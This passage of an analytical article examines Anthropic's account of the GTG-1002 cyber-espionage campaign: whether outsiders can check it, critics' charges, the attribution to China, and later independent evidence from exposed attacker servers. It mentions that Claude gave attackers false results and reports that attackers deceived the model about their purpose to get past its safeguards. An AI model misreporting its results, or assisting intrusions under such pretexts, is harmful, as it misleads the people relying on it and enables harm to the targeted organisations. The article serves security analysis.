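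These conditions make the test weaker evidence about attacks on real companies, but they do not account for the models' autonomy. A model that could not catch its own false claims would have had great difficulty finishing a task this long even once, let alone 23 times. The models may still have hallucinated, but they only had to notice enough of their errors to recover. Zero Energy made this easier because there was a definite way to check whether the model had obtained control. There is no such check for whether a stolen document is secret or valuable, so the result is little evidence about whether models can avoid misjudging documents, one of the errors that troubled GTG-1002.

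Other tests from the same period show that the models still had limits. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* tested the model on real software and hardware. The model solved 39 percent of the challenges rated hard and none of those rated elite, the top category.

None of this can establish what Claude did in September 2025. If anything, the institute's results make it more plausible that the attackers needed their human operators. GPT-5.6 Sol, released by OpenAI in July 2026, failed every attempt at Zero Energy, although more time or different instructions might have helped it. The institute did not report a model completing its earlier simulation until April 2026, and that simulation was a small, weakly defended network with a route in that the designers had deliberately left. GTG-1002 had an easier problem in one respect, because it could try about thirty organisations and needed only a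 few to have a weakness that Claude could find.

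## Can outsiders check the account?

Outsiders can check very little of Anthropic's account of GTG-1002 because Anthropic withheld most of the material they would need. By early December 2026, no victim, government or security firm had publicly confirmed the campaign from its own evidence, and nobody had publicly linked GTG-1002 to a known hacking group.

### What a threat report normally contains

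Security firms publish threat reports partly so that readers can find out whether the same attackers have reached them. The reports usually list indicators of compromise, such as the internet addresses of the attackers' servers and the fingerprints of their files. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file's contents, so identical files have the same one. Outside researchers can also use the list to test whether an attack happened and who was behind it, by looking up the files in shared malware collections and seeing whether the servers appeared in earlier campaigns.

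The Stack, a technology news site, quoted an offensive security specialist known as djnn, who would expect a report like Anthropic's to match the attack to the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue, name the attackers' tools and recommend defences. Anthropic gave only the general types of tools. It published no indicators of compromise, prompts or logs, and did not identify the victims. The company had not answered BleepingComputer's requests for technical information when the outlet published *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025).

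Some of these omissions are easy to defend. Prompts that got past Claude's safeguards could help the next attacker, logs of a data theft may contain the stolen data, and victims often have good reasons to stay anonymous. The danger of publishing server addresses seven weeks after the investigation is less clear. The addresses might have shown the attackers how much Anthropic knew, but the attackers already knew from the bans that Anthropic had found them.

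Matching indicators to a victim's records could have confirmed an attack from a particular server, but not that Claude was running it. Outsiders can sometimes infer the use of a language model from evidence on the victims' side. The security firm Volexity did so in an October 2025 report on a different group, citing nonsensical decisions, the pace of the campaign and the variety of its attacks. Volexity published indicators, but warned that no single piece of evidence could prove that a language model was used. But the best evidence of how much Claude did is in Anthropic's logs. Nobody else had a comparable view, because the attack ran on a platform that Anthropic itself monitors, as Lawfare's *Fighting AI Cyberattacks Starts with Knowing They’re Happening* (2026) points out.

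### Invented, exaggerated or unhelpful?

Critics claimed that the attacks never happened, that Anthropic exaggerated them, or that its report was of little use to defenders. Checking each claim requires different evidence. BleepingComputer described a wave of scepticism, with some people calling the report "made up" and others saying Anthropic had overstated the incident.

There is little evidence that Anthropic invented the attacks. Graham repeated the main claims under oath, and Anthropic says it notified the authorities and affected organisations, which would know if that were untrue. The story is also awkward for Anthropic, since its safeguards failed and its model gave the attackers false results. None of this is independent proof, but critics have not offered evidence of fabrication. They usually argue that the report contains too little to check, which is a reason to withhold belief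 but doesn't suggest that the attacks never took place.

Exaggeration is more plausible. Anthropic had to correct the request rate and has never explained how it calculated Claude's share of the work. The Stack also recalled that in 2024 Jason Clinton, then Anthropic's chief information security officer, wrote that the company's Opus model could identify complex security flaws with trivial prompting. The security researcher Sean Heelan pointed out that the model seemed to have invented both the flaw in Clinton's example and the fix. Clinton replied that he had written for a broad, non-expert audience. The episode is a reason for caution about Anthropic's descriptions of its models' abilities, but it has less bearing on whether a group of hackers used one.

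The third charge is largely right, at least for readers who aren't Anthropic's partners. Kevin Beaumont wrote that "in terms of actionable intelligence, there's nothing in the report", according to CyberScoop. An information security consultant known as Kostas T called it "90% Flex 10% Value". The report mainly advised security teams to experiment with AI for tasks such as detecting threats and responding to incidents. That may be good advice, but it doesn't help a company find out whether GTG-1002 was in its network.

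Klein replied that Anthropic had shared the indicators with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. "It's just not something that we wanted to share with the general public", he told CyberScoop, without explaining why. Private sharing is common, and it may have protected many people indirectly, because a large technology firm can block a malicious server for all its customers. But an organisation outside the arrangement could not search its own records for the indicators. The recipients are much better placed to check Anthropic's account, but none has published a confirmation.

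Beaumont wrote that existing detections would probably catch open-source tools like these, and that the lack of indicators suggested Anthropic wanted to avoid criticism over this. This is possible, but Anthropic itself said in its report that the group relied overwhelmingly on standard open-source tools. It would have gained little by hiding indicators that showed the same thing.

Jen Easterly was more generous. She gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks, but wanted to know how often humans had intervened, where the model had hallucinated and how reliable its output was. She wrote that without prompts, code samples and examples of failure, defenders would find it harder to learn and to anticipate what came next. Anthropic could have answered several of her questions with a table of counts that would not have helped attackers.

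### The marketing charge

The security researcher Daniel Card called the report "marketing guff". When Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, expressed alarm at the news, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told him that he was being manipulated by people who wanted "regulatory capture", the bending of rules to suit the companies they govern. LeCun accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to frighten people so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence.

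Anthropic has something to gain. A report that its model did the work of a team of hackers advertises the model's power, and Anthropic ended the report by recommending AI for defence, which it sells. It also wants the government to restrict exports of AI chips to China, and Graham used the campaign to argue for this. LeCun had an interest too, since Meta had built much of its AI strategy on models anyone could download.

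An interest like this affects how far to trust claims that nobody can check. It is a good reason to doubt Anthropic's choice of adjectives, and perhaps its estimate of Claude's share of the work, since the company could have chosen a flattering number. But most of the security industry has something to sell and still reports real attacks. LeCun's specific charge also fits the November report poorly, because Anthropic used the report to ask for better detection, more sharing of threat information and stronger safeguards, and did not mention open models.

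### Was it the Chinese state?

In its full report, Anthropic stated as fact that a Chinese state-sponsored group had conducted the operation. Elsewhere, including in Graham's testimony, the company called this an assessment made with "high confidence". Attribution relies on incomplete evidence, so even a confident assessment can be wrong.

The reasons for the judgement are in Klein's interview with CyberScoop and Graham's statement to the House Committee on Homeland Security. Neither gives enough detail for an outsider to repeat the analysis.

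Klein said the group's infrastructure overlapped with that of earlier Chinese state-sponsored hackers. Graham mentioned technical evidence from the network that the group controlled and used to hide its origin. This is potentially the strongest evidence, because an impostor would need access to the other group's servers. Its strength depends on the kind of overlap. Sole control of the same private server would be strong evidence, but an address at the same hosting company would show almost nothing, since anyone can rent one. Anthropic has not said which kind it found or which earlier groups it meant.

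Klein also cited overlaps in the hackers' behaviour. Behaviour is easier to copy than servers, particularly after other firms have described it in public reports, and it is less distinctive when a group uses tools that anyone can download.

Klein said the targets strongly matched the likely goals of China's civilian intelligence service, the Ministry of State Security. Graham said they aligned with known targets of the Chinese Communist Party. An impostor could choose such targets to implicate China, but attacking thirty of them would take a lot of effort. The match is weaker evidence because many intelligence services are interested in technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and governments. The targets' names might show a pattern that would interest only one country, but Anthropic has published only their sectors.

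The group mostly worked "9am to 6pm like a standard bureaucrat" and took weekends off, Klein said. Graham added that it observed lunch breaks. This suggests people with office jobs, but private contractors and criminal businesses can keep office hours too. Taiwan, Singapore, the Philippines and Western Australia share China's time zone. Working hours are also easy to fake, because hackers can choose when to log in. The two weeks before detection and the ten-day investigation include only three or four weekends, so there is little evidence that the group regularly took them off unless Anthropic's logs go back further.

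Klein said the group seemed to stop work for a Chinese holiday during the operation, and Graham spoke of national holidays in the plural. A holiday could help distinguish China from neighbours in the same time zone. But the first confirmed attacks came around the start of September 2025 and the ten-day investigation ended before October, and China had no public holiday between early June and 1 October. The group may have been using Claude for months before those attacks, or Anthropic may have counted a date that is not a day off, such as the 3 September anniversary of the end of the Second World War. Anthropic could clear this up by naming the holiday.

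Together, these clues make a Chinese group the best available explanation, since an impostor would have had to fake all of them. They are weaker evidence that the state directed the group, because employees, contractors and patriotic freelancers could all have kept those hours and attacked those targets. Klein said he could not disclose everything that pointed to China, so Anthropic's confidence may rest on better evidence than it has made public.

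On 14 November, Lin Jian, a spokesperson for China's Foreign Ministry, said he was not familiar with the report, but objected to "accusations made without evidence" and said that China opposed hacking. The headline of The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025), a reprinted New York Times story, uses the word "refuted" for China's response, which is too strong given that Lin said he was not familiar with the report. China routinely rejects such accusations, so the denial is weak evidence either way. Lin had a point about the evidence, because Anthropic had published almost none by then.

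### Why would a state use Claude?

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would choose a major American model when they had private models of their own. Anthropic and its competitors have large security teams, so the hackers could expect to be caught. Saade told CyberScoop that she would have built something in-house, and concluded that the group "did want to be seen". She suggested that Beijing was perhaps showing Washington that its hackers could do exactly what people feared. The Grugq, a well-known pseudonymous security researcher, asked more drily why China's hackers needed Anthropic if their country was doing so well in AI.

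Graham answered that American technology was the state of the art. He said the attackers had probably picked Claude for its advanced coding and its ability to work as an agent. He attributed the American lead to US restrictions on chip exports, but his explanation of the attackers' choice doesn't depend on that, because people often choose the best tool for a difficult job, even at some risk.

The group hid where its traffic came from, spread its work over many accounts and lied to Claude about its purpose, which fits badly with the idea that it was sending a message. A group that wanted publicity could have skipped these steps, and could not have known that Anthropic would publish anything. The choice of an American model was not unusual, since OpenAI had also reported hackers with suspected links to China using its models. Anthropic is therefore not the only source for this kind of behaviour.

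### Repetition without confirmation

Many official and expert sources have since described the campaign, which can make the evidence look broader than it is. *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, an entry in the industry catalogue MITRE ATT&CK, cites Anthropic's report for the techniques it lists. It attributes the campaign to a "likely China nexus" actor, which is more cautious than Anthropic's description. Guru and colleagues later mentioned three techniques that are missing from MITRE's list, including remote logins to other machines. Anthropic evidently has evidence that nobody could reconstruct from the public report.

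Kaspersky ICS CERT (2026), the industrial security team of the Russian company Kaspersky, repeated the account in a March round-up and called GTG-1002 a "Chinese-speaking group". That is a different claim from state sponsorship, and the round-up gave no new evidence for it. Malpedia's *GTG-1002*, an entry in a catalogue of malware and hacking groups, lists no malware and no other names for the group.

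Rob Joyce, a former director of cybersecurity at the US National Security Agency, also took the account seriously. In a talk that month, he used Anthropic's report to argue that AI-enabled attacks were already a reality and said the hackers' method worked, according to Joyce Cyber's *RSA Vulnerability Talk Coverage* (2026). His experience makes him a good judge of whether the account is plausible, but he was commenting on Anthropic's evidence and added none of his own.

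The lack of confirmation is not strong evidence against Anthropic's account either. Organisations seldom choose to disclose that spies have stolen their data, and governments often keep such investigations secret, so a real campaign with about four victims could easily leave no other public trace.

### The September 2026 report

Anthropic's next major threat report was much easier to check, because in September 2026 Anthropic published indicators for several groups, including internet addresses the attackers had used. Its most detailed case was a Russian espionage operation, labelled GTG-20006, that used Claude to build and run phishing campaigns, steal mailboxes and rebuild its malware whenever security software recognised it. Anthropic counted more than 20 targeted organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. That count includes some that appeared only in the group's planning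 or reconnaissance, although CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* describes them all as "hit".

In another case, Anthropic linked hackers who used Claude to Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western intelligence agencies say belongs to Russia's foreign intelligence service. *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026) reports that Microsoft had already published an investigation of the same method of attacking guests through hotel Wi-Fi, and had connected it to a branch of Midnight Blizzard. Microsoft's work supports only part of Anthropic's account and does not establish what Claude did, but Anthropic's account of GTG-1002 has never had even this kind of outside check.

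Martin wrote that security experts had largely applauded the report, and contrasted its indicators with similar OpenAI reports. One of those experts, David Agranovich, who founded Meta's threat-disruption team and now works at Google, warned that companies would stop sharing such cases unless someone encouraged or required them to. That is a fair warning to the critics of November 2025, but the reception also suggests that their request was reasonable and that Anthropic could meet it.

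The new report added little that outsiders could use to check the November case. Anthropic released no indicators for GTG-1002 and mentioned it by name once, apparently as "GTG-10002". The new report also called the case a "suspected state-sponsored campaign", which is weaker than the original report's unqualified statement. This may just be loose wording, since the new report used "suspected" for state groups in general.

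Anthropic wrote in the September report that sophistication was no longer a reliable signal of who was behind an operation, because AI lets individuals do what once took a well-funded team. GTG-1002's professional appearance is therefore weaker evidence of state backing than it would once have been. Anthropic also described GTG-10007, a group of Chinese-speaking operators that targeted about fifty organisations, including foreign governments. It traced them to Changsha and identified two as undergraduates, one of whom was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. Chinese hackers who pursue targets of interest to the state may be employees, contractors or students hoping for a job, and the public evidence on GTG-1002 is not enough to show which of these its operators were.

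### Evidence from the attackers' own servers

Researchers working independently of Anthropic were able to find hackers using Claude Code because the hackers had left their servers open. In June 2026, the security firm Hunt.io was tracing known malware when it found a publicly readable folder of 2,431 files. *Suspected Chinese Operators Use Claude Code and DeepSeek* (2026) describes stolen source code, attack scripts, copied login pages and notes in Simplified Chinese. The operators had broken into government systems in Afghanistan and Thailand, compromised two Taiwanese companies, and scanned more than 5,890 government hosts in ten countries.

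In the logs, Claude Code ran the commands and kept track of the sessions, while a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek did the reasoning and wrote the scripts. This partly answers Saade and the Grugq, because these suspected Chinese hackers did use a Chinese model, though inside an American program. It also makes the word "Claude" ambiguous. If DeepSeek's model made all the decisions, Claude Code was only the software that carried them out, and Anthropic may have seen little of the operation.

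Hunt.io published the server addresses and file fingerprints. It considered the activity consistent with hackers based in China but did not name a group. Paganini's headline, *Claude Code and DeepSeek Powered Chinese Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2026), was less cautious. Hunt.io compared the case with Anthropic's November disclosure but did not claim that the same people were responsible. Its September report, *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems* (2026), described another operation with different servers, tools and targets. The targets included the historical archives of the Kuomintang, a Taiwanese political party.

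The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (2026) describes another open server, discovered earlier. Its operator used Claude Code and a second agent, OpenClaw, to support attacks and organise the work. The operation scanned millions of targets for one known flaw and confirmed more than 900 successful break-ins. It had no stated connection to China.

These findings show that hackers can get useful work out of such tools, which some critics had doubted. They make an operation like GTG-1002's more plausible, and they come from firms with no obvious reason to favor Anthropic. But they cannot confirm that the operation took place as described. The attackers in these cases were working at least several months later, in some cases with newer models. By then Anthropic had publicly reported that the method worked, and some of them may have got the idea from its report.
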